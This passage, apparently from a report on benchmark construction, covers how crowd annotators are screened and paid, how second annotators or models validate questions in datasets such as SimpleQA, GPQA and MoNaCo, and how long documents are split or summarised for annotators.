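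Neither of the usual countermeasures has clearly worked. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI and suspected none of them of using it, compared with four of another 50 who weren't asked. The groups were small, so the difference could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting for 51 people and estimated that at least 27.5% still used AI. That is well below the earlier figure, but in 29.4% of responses people gave answers such as "yes" to open-ended questions or wrote about something unrelated. The keystroke record was missing for 13.7% of responses, probably because the participant had disabled the recording script.

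### Filters on track record and location

Screening usually begins with a platform filter that hides the job from workers with too few completed tasks or too low an approval rate, the share of their past tasks that clients accepted. SQuAD required 1,000 completed tasks and a 97% approval rate, and QuALITY required slightly more. The filter costs nothing and should remove beginners and people whose work clients often reject.

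Kay's results suggest that filtering workers by approval rate no longer removes careless ones. Workers who passed the filter failed the attention checks more often than workers in the open sample, 61% against 47%. Kay thinks that many of them regularly answer carelessly and that clients accept the work anyway. A client with hundreds of cheap submissions has little reason to read each one.

The filter can also shut out good workers. Newcomers can't apply, however skilled they are. A worker with 1,000 completed tasks and a clean record would fall to a 97% approval rate, below QuALITY's threshold, if a single client rejected a batch of 30. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026), Krystal Kauffman, a former Mechanical Turk worker and an organiser with the workers' group Turkopticon, lists mass rejections of completed work as a common problem.

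Benchmark builders often use a worker's country as a stand-in for language. This excludes fluent speakers who live elsewhere, and it depends on the platform having accurate location data. The platform's attempts to enforce location rules can also harm workers. Kauffman says that Mechanical Turk's security rules could ban people for sharing an internet address, even within the same household. For HeQ, Cohen and colleagues instead let applicants vouch for their own Hebrew, and the trial that followed would soon have exposed any false claims.

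### Tests and trial work

Candidates then take a qualification task, which screens out people who can't do the work or haven't understood the instructions. Multiple-choice tests used to do this well, but current AI models can pass them. Xu and Malkin gave the comprehension question from their survey to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and all three got it right. Yet only 67.4% of suspected AI users answered it correctly, compared with 90.9% of other participants. Xu and Malkin think that people used AI for the questions that required typing and clicked through the rest. For now, a comprehension question still catches some cheats, mainly those who don't use AI for every question.

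A trial batch is harder to fake because the applicant does the real job and the builders read the result. HeQ's applicants wrote questions and marked the answers in given paragraphs. Cohen and colleagues checked whether the marked answers were correct and complete, whether the questions merely repeated the paragraph's words, and whether the writing was clear and without frequent typing errors. HyperBrowseComp's annotators attended a presentation of the guidelines and a question session, then wrote a sample set. A core team member reviewed each set and sent comments if the questions weren't good enough. Annotators could join once the team approved their samples.

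MADQA had the strictest trial. The builders gave 20 of the vendor's annotators the same guidelines and the same group of documents, and then checked the resulting questions in two steps:

1. They gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model, each question together with the pages that the annotator had marked as evidence. If GPT-5 failed to answer correctly, they flagged the question.
2. A person reviewed the flagged questions. Only annotators with no errors in this review went on to work on the benchmark.

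Annotators can be compared fairly because they all get the same documents. Checking questions with GPT-5 first saves a lot of reading, since a question is probably sound if GPT-5 gives the same answer as the annotator. But nobody looks at a question if the annotator and GPT-5 make the same mistake.

Requiring zero errors also makes the outcome depend considerably on luck. If the trial had 20 questions, for instance, an annotator who gets 5% wrong would have a 36% chance of a perfect record, and one who gets 2% wrong would still fail one time in three. The rule is most reliable at removing people who make many mistakes. It is less effective at catching dull or trivial questions, which can be correct.

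After the trial, one of the MADQA builders' own domain experts stayed in constant contact with the vendor's staff to settle doubtful cases. Once the first version was complete, the builders reviewed the questions that neither the models nor the human test-takers had answered correctly. They replaced fewer than 1% of the gold answers, mostly because of typing errors, and extended fewer than 5%. Human test-takers who received the right pages scored 99.4%. That score may slightly overstate the answer key's accuracy, because the builders had revised the key after seeing which questions people got wrong.

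Trials exclude people who can't spare the time, which matters more when the trial, unlike QuALITY's, is unpaid.

### Feedback rounds

Feedback addresses a different failure, the annotator who understands the task but writes questions that are too easy. Cohen and colleagues graded HeQ's questions on four levels:

- Rejected questions had language errors, were unclear, or carried the label "unanswerable" although the paragraph at least partly answered them.
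- Verified questions were acceptable but easy, often because they reused the paragraph's wording.
- Good questions used clearly different words or sentence structure from the relevant sentence.
- Gold questions required the reader to infer something.

The grades give annotators a goal beyond a correct answer. At first Cohen and colleagues sent personal comments to every annotator after each task. Later they picked experienced annotators at random for feedback, which left more time for newcomers. They offered more work to annotators who improved and disqualified those who didn't.

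Most annotators reportedly improved markedly after several rounds of feedback. The study had no comparison group without feedback, however, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Separating the two effects would require a randomised comparison of trained and untrained workers.

Cohen and colleagues reviewed 34% of the data by hand, including the whole development and test sets, and rejected 6.36%, mostly from annotators they had disqualified. They then drew 200 questions at random from the finished benchmark. Of the 100 about Wikipedia articles, 93 were sound, as were 97 of the 100 about technology news. The process therefore left a small share of flawed questions, though with samples of 100, each figure could be off by three to five points.

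A comparison with ParaShoot, an earlier Hebrew benchmark, also suggests that the effort was worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues trained one model on ParaShoot and another on an equal number of HeQ questions, and the HeQ model did better, even on ParaShoot's test set. HeQ also differs from ParaShoot in its texts and in how its writers made unanswerable questions, so feedback can't explain all of the difference in performance.

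Aji and colleagues describe how the core team for HyperBrowseComp chose validators from people who had consistently written good questions. Someone who has struggled to write a question with only one possible answer probably knows how such questions go wrong. But the writers and validators come from the same small group and share its idea of a good question, so a validator is unlikely to notice the group's blind spots.

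### Catch questions and removal

During the work, builders also include catch questions, which typically tell the worker to choose a particular option, such as "strongly disagree". They catch people who click without reading, though Kay's results show how many slip through. AI models pass these questions easily.

Free-text catch questions have held up better. When Xu and Malkin asked people for the shape of a red ball, about 80% of suspected AI users wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while 69% of the others said it was round or a circle. They also asked whom people would invite to dinner. Of the 46 suspected AI users, 16 chose a scientist or technologist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the 153 other participants. These patterns are useful across a whole sample but risky as a test of one person, since plenty of people know the word "sphere". They will also change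 as AI models change.

Builders then have to decide what to do about workers they suspect of using AI. Of the 44 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had seen AI-written answers, 25 excluded the answers from their data and six kept them without special treatment. Seventeen rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers, and seven withheld payment. Thirteen took no action.

These researchers often had weak grounds for suspecting AI use. Most relied on writing style, and 28 of the 44 treated unusually fast work as a sign. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes over the survey, and the others took about six. The difference was not statistically significant, and it gives no support to the idea that AI users are quick. Rejecting fast work would mostly remove honest workers and people who click at random. Two human raters who judged the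 same responses by eye missed 11 of the 46 suspected AI users and accused six people whom the keystroke evidence had cleared.

A wrongly accused worker loses the fee and ends up with a lower approval rate, which makes it harder to get other jobs. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including workers they suspected, and dealt with the doubtful answers in the analysis. Builders can afford this for a five-minute survey, but it would be expensive for a reading task that pays $15, as some of QuALITY's did, with a crowd like the one Xu and Malkin found on Mechanical Turk.

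### Pay and conditions

Prolific requires clients to pay at least $8 an hour and Connect requires $6.50. Mechanical Turk's minimum was one cent per task. Kay cites a 2016 Pew Research Center estimate that 61% of Mechanical Turk tasks paid less than ten cents and 52% of workers there earned less than $5 an hour. Kay also cites later work by Moss and colleagues as a counterpoint. SQuAD and QuALITY paid more, from $9 to about $21 an hour.

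Better pay doesn't guarantee honest work. Xu and Malkin paid $15 an hour on both platforms, but most of their Mechanical Turk participants still seem to have used AI. By 2025 the people who answered such advertisements may have been a different group from those who worked on Mechanical Turk ten years earlier.

According to workers, Mechanical Turk gave clients nearly all the power. Krista Pawloski, who started on the platform in 2008 while on maternity leave and later became a lead organiser of Turkopticon, writes in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race* that clients could refuse to pay for finished work without consequences. Some misrepresented a task's content or length. Clients could also use pseudonyms, so workers often didn't know whose data they were making. Workers responded by rating clients on Turkopticon, which collected more than half a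 million reviews and, in recent years, helped over 1,000 workers reverse mistaken suspensions.

Kauffman relied on the platform for full-time income after a serious illness made working from home necessary, and says that many others were carers, single parents or people with disabilities. Both writers campaign for data workers, so they dwell on the worst parts of the work. But the Pew figures support their account of pay, and anyone who uses an approval rate to measure quality should take unexplained rejections seriously.

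### After Mechanical Turk

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026. Kauffman says a banner announced the closure to some users on August 25 and a bulk email followed two days later, so workers had about a month's notice. AlternativeTo's *Amazon Mechanical Turk will permanently close on September 30, 2026* (2026) reports that the closure also removed Mechanical Turk workers from two other Amazon products, SageMaker Ground Truth (a data-labelling service) and Augmented AI.

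Nobody can now repeat the procedures behind SQuAD or QuALITY exactly. The instructions, pay rates and tests will work elsewhere, but the 1,000-task requirement referred to records on Mechanical Turk, which no longer exists, and workers with spotless records there presumably have to start from zero on another platform. If a researcher repeats an old protocol on Prolific and gets better or worse questions, the change of workforce could explain the difference as easily as the protocol could. This problem existed before the closure made it obvious, since a repeat of SQuAD on Mechanical Turk in 2025 would have drawn on the crowd that Xu and Malkin found there.

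Transaction histories will be available only until January 28, 2027, so benchmark builders who haven't saved theirs have less than two months to do so. Few papers fully describe their annotators, so for many older benchmarks these histories may be the best remaining evidence of how much of the work each annotator did.

Many researchers had already moved away from Mechanical Turk. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 53 of the 100 researchers with crowdsourcing experience had used Prolific and 47 had used Mechanical Turk. Pawloski names Prolific, Outlier, Appen, Mercor and Telus as the competitors that took Mechanical Turk's business. HeQ, MADQA and HyperBrowseComp did not use Mechanical Turk, and their builders selected annotators individually, by trial or personal approval.

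Selecting people this way produces small workforces. HyperBrowseComp has 17 authors for its 13 languages, and since every major contributor became an author, only one or two people probably wrote the questions in some languages. Each writer's habits then have more influence on the benchmark, and a language with one writer needs someone else who can read the questions well enough to check them.

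## How a second annotator checks each question

Even carefully screened writers sometimes misread a text or ask a question with two defensible answers, so builders have a validator check the questions too, at least in the part of the benchmark used for scoring. What the validator sees before deciding largely determines which errors they find. Most builders use one or more of the designs below.

| Design | Steps | Cost | Errors it misses |
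|---|---|---|---|
| Blind validation | The validator answers without seeing the writer's answer, and the builder compares the two | As much reading as the first answer took | Mistakes that both people make |
| Judging a shown answer | The validator sees the question with its answer and accepts or rejects it | Less reading, if the validator goes straight to the relevant passage | Plausible wrong answers, and better answers elsewhere in the text |
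| Choosing among collected answers | Several people answer, then the validator picks the best answer or rejects them all | Several readings before the validator starts | A right answer that nobody gave |
| Checking only disputed questions | The builder pays for a further check only if the first answers differ | One or more extra readings for the disputed share | Wrong answers that the first people agreed on |
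| Expert review | A specialist answers or judges the question and often comments on it | Specialist pay | Slips, and assumptions that the specialist shares with the writer |

QuALITY used blind validation twice on every question, untimed to determine the gold answer and timed to measure difficulty.

### Answering blind: SimpleQA

A blind validator has no answer to copy, so a match between the two answers is real evidence. OpenAI relied on this for SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. The questions come without a source text, so the annotators had to find the answers on the web. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, used this procedure:

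1. The writer composed a question with a single answer that would not change over time, and linked to a web page that supported the answer.
2. A validator answered the question blind and gave one to three sources. The validator also said whether the question had one indisputable answer and whether that answer would stay the same.
3. The builders dropped the question if a ChatGPT model judged that the two answers differed, if the validator objected on either point, or if all the sources came from one website.

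Wei and colleagues then gave 1,000 of the surviving questions to a third annotator. The ChatGPT grader marked 56 of the new answers wrong, and the researchers read all 56. The grader had misjudged 15 of them. The third annotator had made mistakes in another 13, such as giving only a year when the question asked for a full date. The remaining 28 came from faults in the benchmark, so they estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA is wrong. Some of the faulty questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without saying whether by road or by air. For others, reputable sources contradicted each other or two answers were right.

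These 28 faults were found only because the third annotator disagreed. If all three people took the same wrong date from the same web page, the question would pass every check. That could easily happen, since Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. Requiring a second website helps only if that site didn't get the fact from Wikipedia. The 3% should therefore be read as a minimum. Other researchers have since published corrections to SimpleQA.

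### Judging an answer already on the screen

It is usually cheaper to show the validator the answer and ask whether it is right. In *How Do We Answer Complex Questions* (Xu, Li and Choi, 2022), three crowd workers judged each finished question and answer, at 50 cents a judgment. Workers had to reject a pair if the question was unintelligible, rested on a false assumption or combined several questions, or if the answer did not properly address it. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.51 (a measure on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha). Their judgments ruled out 23% of a sample of paragraph-length answers from Natural Questions, most often because the Wikipedia paragraph answered only part of the question.

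So validators can reject a shown answer when the fault is obvious, but they do much worse when a wrong answer looks plausible. One reason is anchoring, the tendency to start from a given value and adjust too little. Seeing an answer also changes the task. Someone who answers blind has to search the text and compare candidates, whereas someone who sees an answer can look for a passage that fits it, and a plausible wrong answer usually has one. Accepting is also less work than rejecting, particularly if the validator must explain a rejection or supply a replacement.

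Survey researchers had this problem long before benchmark builders did. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) reports experiments in which checkers reviewed codes that someone else had assigned to survey answers. Checkers who could see the original codes missed at least half of the errors.

Experts can also miss errors when they see earlier answers. At the US National Center for Health Statistics, staff turned the causes listed on death certificates into numerical codes. Harris and French (1980), in *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, had some of the best coders redo a sample of the records. Experts who worked alone put the original coders' error rate at 4.27%, after a correction for their own mistakes. Experts who could see the original codes and a second coder's codes put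 it at 3.05%, so they probably missed more than a quarter of the errors. Ordinary coders who saw the original codes did better than expected, estimating 3.67%, but they knew that the researchers would review their work, which had rarely happened in earlier years.

The clearest measurement of how much an existing answer sways a reviewer comes from grammar annotation. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), five trained students marked the grammatical structure of 360 sentences in three ways. In one version, a student annotated each sentence from scratch and another student reviewed it. In each of the other two, a student corrected the output of a different parser, a program that marks grammar automatically. Each version produced its own answer key, and Berzak and colleagues scored both parsers against all three.

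| Answer key | Score of the Turbo parser (%) | Score of the RBG parser (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Students worked from scratch | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Students corrected the Turbo parser | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| Students corrected the RBG parser | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The parsers score the same on the key that people made alone, but each comes out several points ahead on the key made by correcting its own output. The students had months of experience and could change anything they disagreed with. Judges who did not know where the answers came from preferred the human-made key in 57% to 64% of the cases where it differed from a corrected one, so the bias towards the parsers also made the keys worse.

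Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested which errors checkers miss. They recruited 2,784 people on Prolific to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI", although the researchers had chosen the figures and planted the errors themselves. People caught 82% of errors where a digit was wrong and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong row or column. They caught 31% of the errors that they could spot only by applying the rules printed on the screen.

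Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to type the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This group rejected fewer wrong figures, but also fewer right ones, and its overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Every participant saw a suggested figure, so the experiment can't show how many of the misses the suggestions caused. People working without a suggestion might also have misapplied the rules.

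*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), however, concludes that its annotators stayed critical of the labels suggested to them. Those who received good suggestions accepted 68% to 73% of them, and the rate hardly changed between two rounds of work. The steady rate suggests that their trust in the suggestions did not grow, but annotators who trusted them too much from the start would also have a steady rate.

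Showing annotators an answer doesn't always save time, either. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowd workers label quotations from community discussions by theme. Workers who saw a model's suggested labels took 66 to 91 seconds per quotation, compared with 54 for those without suggestions on the same material, partly because they also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers who saw suggestions largely adopted them and felt more confident about their answers. Themes are more open to interpretation than most benchmark questions, so annotators may be less influenced by a suggested answer when the text gives a definite one.

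### Choosing among collected answers: NewsQA

NewsQA used separate groups of people to write questions, answer them and validate the answers, so that no answer was favored from the start. The builders rejected questions that reused too many words from the summary points shown to questioners. An average of 2.73 answerers then read the article for each question. Each could highlight an answer, mark the article as having none or reject the question as nonsense. If no two answerers agreed, validators saw the article, the question and every distinct answer, and picked the best answer or rejected them all. Validators reviewed 43.2% of the questions, with an average of 2.48 validators per question.

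Each question required about 3.8 readings of the article, in addition to the questioner's work. Validating every question would have taken 5.2, so checking only the disputed ones saved more than a quarter of the reading. At least two people agreed on an answer for 86.0% of the questions, and that there was no answer for 9.5%. No two people agreed on the other 4.5%, which Trischler and colleagues kept in the release with a special mark.

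The validators thus settled about nine disputes in ten, but some of their agreement may have been chance. If the answerers had given two different answers, a validator had only three choices, so two validators picking at random would agree a third of the time. Two answerers who highlight the same words in a whole article have almost certainly not done so by chance. An answer chosen by the validators' vote is therefore less reliable than one the answerers agreed on, although both count as agreed. The validators also couldn't write a better answer, and they never saw a question if two answerers had made the same mistake.

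### Twenty-five answers to one question: Natural Questions

To study why annotators disagree, four experts who had written the Natural Questions annotation guidelines reviewed a sample of 139 questions for which an annotator had marked a passage as the answer. They sorted each passage into one of three categories, first separately and then by discussion. A "correct" passage answered the question beyond reasonable doubt, a "debatable" one would satisfy one reasonable person but leave another with doubts, and a "wrong" one had no convincing evidence to support it. The experts did the same for short answers.

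| Type of answer | Correct | Correct but debatable | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | 59% | 31% | 10% |
| Short answer | 51% | 33% | 16% |

Kwiatkowski and colleagues count debatable answers as correct, which gives the benchmark a precision of 90% for passages and 84% for short answers. This is reasonable if the aim is to help the person who typed the question into a search engine, but generous for an answer key, because a system could lose a point for declining to give an answer that a reasonable person would doubt.

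The builders then collected 24 more annotations for each question. When at least 10 of the 25 annotators had found an answer on the page, the experts accepted the original passage in 114 of 122 cases. When fewer than 10 had, the experts rejected about a third of the passages. When annotators split fairly evenly over whether the page had an answer, most of the disagreement involved debatable passages, and few of the splits came from carelessness.

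As with SQuAD, annotators could also agree on the answer and still mark different text. Asked where blood goes after it leaves the right ventricle, six annotators marked "to the lungs", four marked "the lungs" and four marked "lungs". Six others marked something more exact, such as a phrase naming the valve and the arteries, and five decided that the page had no adequate short answer. By those counts, two annotators drawn at random would have marked the same words only about one time in ten. This was the most extreme case, but on average the most popular short answer still made up only 64% of the short answers given.

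Kwiatkowski and colleagues accounted for this variation in their scoring. If at least two of a question's five annotators found an answer, a system must return one of their answers. Otherwise, it must say that there is no answer. Accepting several answers keeps good systems from losing points over arbitrary differences in highlighting, but it also rewards some mistakes, as SQuAD's rule does.

The 25 annotations also show how unreliable a single check can be. One annotator, scored by this method against five other people's annotations, reached an F1 of 73.4 for passages, while the pooled choice of 20 annotators reached 87.2. The extra annotations for these 139 questions would have taken about 74 hours at the usual pace.

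### Expert review: GPQA and LongBench v2

Some questions are too specialised for crowd workers to check. GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who held or were studying for a doctorate in the field wrote them. A second expert in the same field answered and criticised each question, and the writer revised it. Another expert then answered the revised version. Finally, skilled people from other fields tried to answer it with free use of the web.

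Each question is revised between the two expert checks, so a good idea can survive a clumsy first draft, and a new expert tests the revised version. Even so, the experts answered only 65% correctly, or 74% after excluding clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. People from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they spent more than half an hour per question on average. When an expert misses a question, the builder still has to find out whether the question, the gold answer or the expert is wrong. Rein and colleagues could do this partly because experts saw the writer's explanation after answering, but seeing it also sways experts somewhat toward the writer's answer.

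*LongBench v2* relies even more on the second annotator. It consists of 503 multiple-choice questions on texts of about 8,000 to 2 million words, and Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) paid about 25 yuan ($3.50) for each expert review. The validator first checked that the question met the guidelines, then tried to answer it using a search tool, and could give up after 15 minutes. The validator saw the gold answer and the writer's evidence only after this attempt, and then decided whether that answer was fully correct. If the validator had answered correctly within three minutes, the question went back to the writer as too easy. Validators also sent back 4% of submissions for wrong answers and 4% for unsuitable questions. The builders dropped a question after more than five failed revisions.

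Before seeing the writers' answers, the validators answered only 53.7% of the final questions correctly. For the other 46.3%, confirmation of the gold answer came from a validator who had answered wrongly or given up, and had then read the writer's answer and evidence. Few people would then go back through a 50,000-word text to look for counter-evidence, especially for a flat fee.

Bai and colleagues then checked 70 questions themselves and found 68 completely correct, so they estimate an error rate of about 3%. With only two errors in 70, the true rate could be from under 1% to about 10%. They also judged the answers using the writers' evidence, so they could have missed the same errors as the validators. The whole set cost 100,000 yuan, or nearly $28 a question, about three times as much per question as QuALITY.

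### When a model helps to check: MoNaCo

A cheaper option is to have a language model give the second opinion and pay another person only when the model and the first annotator disagree. Saving money mattered for *MoNaCo* because each of its 1,315 questions requires a lot of reading. One question is whether left-wing parties in Europe are more likely than right-wing ones to have a woman as leader, and the evidence is spread over 719 Wikipedia pages. Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) broke the questions into about 90,000 smaller ones, each of which a crowd worker could answer from a single page.

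If a small question had a single answer, GPT-4o also answered it and judged whether its answer matched the worker's. If the two didn't match, more workers answered, one at a time, until two answers agreed. At 20 cents per answer, having a second worker answer every single-answer question would have cost about $16,000. GPT-4o was less reliable on questions that call for a list, so two workers always answered those. If their lists weren't similar in length with mostly the same entries, a third worker joined in.

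Wolfson and colleagues also rechecked some "no answer" verdicts. Workers first labelled 5,363 small questions unanswerable. The builders sent out 2,398 of these again because the worker had given a weak reason or none, and this second round produced answers for more than half. Marking a question unanswerable is the easiest response, so it needs checking as much as a wrong answer does.

Like MADQA's trial, this design cannot catch a mistake that the worker and the model share. Berzak and colleagues offer some reassurance. When both of their parsers gave the same output and a student approved it, judges did not consistently prefer the human-made key. But those parsers worked separately, whereas a crowd worker who pastes the question into ChatGPT may simply be submitting GPT-4o's answer, and the check then compares the model with itself. Small errors also add up, since a typical MoNaCo question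 depends on the answers to 23 smaller questions. If 1% of those answers were wrong, about one question in five would contain a mistake somewhere, though not every mistake would change the final answer. The builders did check the final answers to all the main questions by hand.

Using a model as the checker also creates a subtler bias in that model's favour. Suppose a worker makes a mistake. If GPT-4o has the right answer, the disagreement brings in another worker, who will probably correct the key. If GPT-4o makes the same mistake, the key stays wrong and any model with the right answer loses the point. Wolfson and colleagues then tested GPT-4o along with other models. The effect is probably small, but it is in the same direction as the parser results.

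Other builders use models to filter out easy questions, which biases the benchmark in the opposite direction. For SimpleQA, the question writer compared the gold answer with answers from four OpenAI models and could continue only if at least one model was wrong. For LongBench v2, three models answered each question before any human review, and the writer had to revise it if all three were right. These filters lower the scores of the models they use, because they remove questions that all of those models answered correctly.

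The size of this penalty is uncertain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which played no part in the filter, answered 28.9% of SimpleQA correctly and OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 38.2%, so the questions aren't hard only for OpenAI's models. Among the questions each model attempted, Claude was right more often, at 44.5% against 38.0%, but it also declined far more questions and may have skipped the hardest ones. On LongBench v2, GPT-4o-mini, which was part of the filter, scored 29.3%, while two Llama models that weren't scored 30.0% and 31.6%. Any penalty was too small to put GPT-4o-mini far below the Llama models, although it might have beaten them without the filter.

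A difficulty filter, which removes questions that models answer correctly, raises the share of wrong gold answers in a benchmark. If the gold answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question looks hard and passes the filter. Suppose that writers submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong gold answers, and that the filter removes the 60% of sound questions that the models can answer. That leaves 380 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to nearly 12%. The filters for SimpleQA and LongBench v2 were probably milder than this, and people checked the questions in both benchmarks afterwards. Human checks matter more after such a filter, and a blind check is the best choice because the faulty questions look like hard ones.

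### What agreement filters remove

Many benchmark builders keep a question only if the annotators agree on its answer. This removes a lot of bad questions, including nonsensical ones and those with two right answers, but it also removes good questions that people find hard. Trischler and colleagues would have lost 43.2% of NewsQA if they had kept only the questions on which answerers agreed, though validators later settled most of those disputes. Requiring GPQA's experts to match the writer's answer would have removed many questions that an expert had simply answered incorrectly.

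A majority vote can also discard the right answer. In the study by Harris and French, three coders independently coded each death certificate. When they split two to one, an expert working alone agreed with the majority in about 80% of cases and with the minority in 23%, which add up to more than 100% because the expert could accept both codes. On records that the experts thought could be coded in more than one way, the expert agreed with the minority in 41% of cases. Those records also listed more medical conditions, 4.4 on average against 3.0 for the rest, so majority voting would discard more right answers on complicated records. Coding a death certificate isn't the same as answering a question about a text, but a long text with many relevant details probably causes similar problems.

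Whether this is a loss depends on the purpose of the benchmark. SimpleQA is meant to contain only questions with one indisputable answer, so removing debatable ones fits its aim. Natural Questions is meant to represent what people ask a search engine, and a strict filter would have made it less realistic by removing many of the debatable 31%.

Keeping only the questions on which two people agreed also raises measured human accuracy, because a third person will usually agree on them too. SimpleQA's third annotator matched the answer key on 94.4% of the sampled questions, as scored by the automatic grader, but two people had already agreed on all of those questions. The score would presumably have been lower on everything the writers submitted. Wei and colleagues don't say how many questions the matching rule removed, so a reader can't work out how much lower. Trischler and colleagues marked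 their unresolved questions and released them with the rest, which took no extra work and lets other researchers score systems with or without them.

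## How long documents are split and grouped for annotators

Writers and validators both have to read the text, and with a long document the reading takes up most of their time. Suppose a person needs R minutes to read the document and then t minutes for each question, and handles q questions about it. Each question then costs that person

R/q + t

minutes. A QuALITY text takes about 25 minutes to read. With t = 1.5, someone who reads it for the sake of one question spends 26.5 minutes on that question. If 20 questions share the reading, as they did for QuALITY's validators, each one takes 2.75 minutes. At the $16 an hour those validators earned, that is 73 cents instead of about $7.

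Most of the time saved by sharing a text comes from the first few questions. Forty questions per text would cut the time per question only to about 2.1 minutes, and a writer may run out of good questions before then. Sharing doesn't save enough time on very long texts. A novel of 150,000 words takes ten hours to read at 250 words a minute, which still adds half an hour to each of 20 questions, and a validator who answers blind has to read it all again. Memory is also a limit, which the formula leaves out. A writer who wants to connect page 3 to page 90 in a question has to remember page 3 when they get to page 90.

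Builders therefore show each person less text, look for people who have already read the documents, or drop the questions that require the most reading. Each choice affects which questions the benchmark can include.

### Chunks small enough for a phone

FiRA is a set of labels for testing how well search programs find answers inside documents. To build it, Hofstätter, Zlabinger and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Grained Relevance Annotations for Multi-Task Document Ranking and Question Answering*, started from 43 web searches and 1,990 documents that experts had already judged relevant to those searches. They split each document into chunks to show annotators separately. Each chunk held whole sentences, up to about 130 words, which is as much as fits on a smartphone screen.

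The annotators were 87 computer science students, who saw one chunk at a time next to the search query. They labelled each chunk as wrong, on topic, a partial answer or a perfect answer, and marked the relevant words in partial and perfect answers. At least three students judged each of the roughly 24,200 chunks.

Showing annotators short chunks in random order should keep them equally attentive to every part of a document. In MS MARCO, an earlier dataset whose annotators saw a ranked list of passages, the answers draw heavily on words near the start of a passage. Hofstätter and colleagues suspected that annotators had stopped reading passages too early. They tested their own students for this by swapping the two halves of the text in half of the cases. The students showed no preference for the start, whether or not the halves were swapped.

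Annotators marked fewer words at the edges of a chunk. In unchanged chunks, the dip came in the first and last tenth of the text. In swapped chunks, it came in the middle of the original text, which now sat at the top and bottom of the screen. So a sentence next to a cut is less likely to be marked as an answer, probably because the annotator can't see what comes before or after it. Hofstätter and colleagues planned to show neighbouring sentences in future, which would give annotators slightly more to read.

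By majority vote, 1,286 chunks contained a perfect answer and 3,145 contained a partial one. The students could not record which partial answers together formed a complete one, so the labels can't be used to test whether a system combines them. Because annotators' time was limited, Hofstätter and colleagues had them label only the first 30 chunks of each document, or roughly 3,900 words. Most documents fit within that limit, and half had under 1,200 words. Relevant passages were more common near the start of a document, though a good number came late.

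FiRA's queries came from real searches, so splitting the documents could hide answers but couldn't make the questions simpler. But when annotators write questions about the chunks they read, splitting limits the questions too.

### Writing from a summary or an abstract

NarrativeQA's question writers worked from summaries, which let them ask about a whole book or film script without reading it. The average book or script in the set would take about four hours to read, while a 600-word summary takes less than three minutes. A summary also puts events from distant chapters side by side and, as in NewsQA, keeps writers from copying from the full text.

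But whoever wrote the summary has already decided which events matter, so minor characters, descriptions and hints rarely get into the questions. If the summary has a mistake, the gold answer will have it too. Question writers working from a plot overview also asked little about causes, as the small share of "why" questions shows.

Research papers come with an abstract, a summary their authors wrote. *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (2021) introduced Qasper, which has 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on natural language processing. The 25 question writers, who knew the field, picked papers that interested them, read only the title and abstract, and asked what they still wanted to know. A separate group of 51 people answered the questions from the full papers and marked the evidence.

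This is the most natural of the shortcuts, because people often decide from an abstract whether to read on. The questions also draw on more of the text than one might expect. Of the answerable questions whose evidence was all in the text, 55.5% needed more than one paragraph, and no single section, such as the introduction, held most of the evidence. But a third of a sample of 200 questions would have suited almost any paper in the field ("What datasets do they use?"), and about 10% of the answers marked the question as unanswerable from the paper.

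Qasper moves the reading from the people who write the questions to the people who answer them. With an average of 3.2 questions per paper, a 20-minute reading adds about six minutes to each question. The builders paid by the hour, about $25 on average, so that nobody had a reason to rush. People can still miss things when they have the whole document. When the builders checked 100 questions that several people had answered, only 207 of the 273 answers were correct, although 98 of the questions had at least one correct answer.

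### Starting from the answer

Finding the answer to a question in a long text can be harder than writing the question. To reduce annotators' cognitive load, Ko, Dalton and colleagues (2021), in *Discourse Comprehension*, had them start from the answer. Annotators read the first 20 sentences of a news article. For each new sentence, they wrote a question that the sentence answered and linked the question to the earlier sentence that would make a reader ask it. Each annotator wrote about 18 questions per article, and the finished dataset, DCQA, has 22,394 questions about 606 articles.

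Ko and colleagues also collected answers for questions from INQUISITIVE, an earlier set, so they could compare this with the usual order. Readers had asked those questions while reading the start of a news article, without knowing what came next. Two trained annotators then searched the articles for answers. They agreed completely on only 42.7% of the questions for which at least one of them found an answer.

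Working backwards also brings question and answer closer together. In DCQA, 48.8% of the answers are in the sentence right after the one that prompted the question, and 27.0% are five or more sentences away. For INQUISITIVE, the figures are 18.1% and 54.1%. Close answers are easier to find. When an expert looked for DCQA's gold answers, he picked the right sentence 81.8% of the time if it came next and 57.1% if it was at least five sentences away. In most of the cases where he chose a different sentence, he thought both answers were reasonable, and he tended to pick the earlier one, which would be marked wrong if a system chose it.

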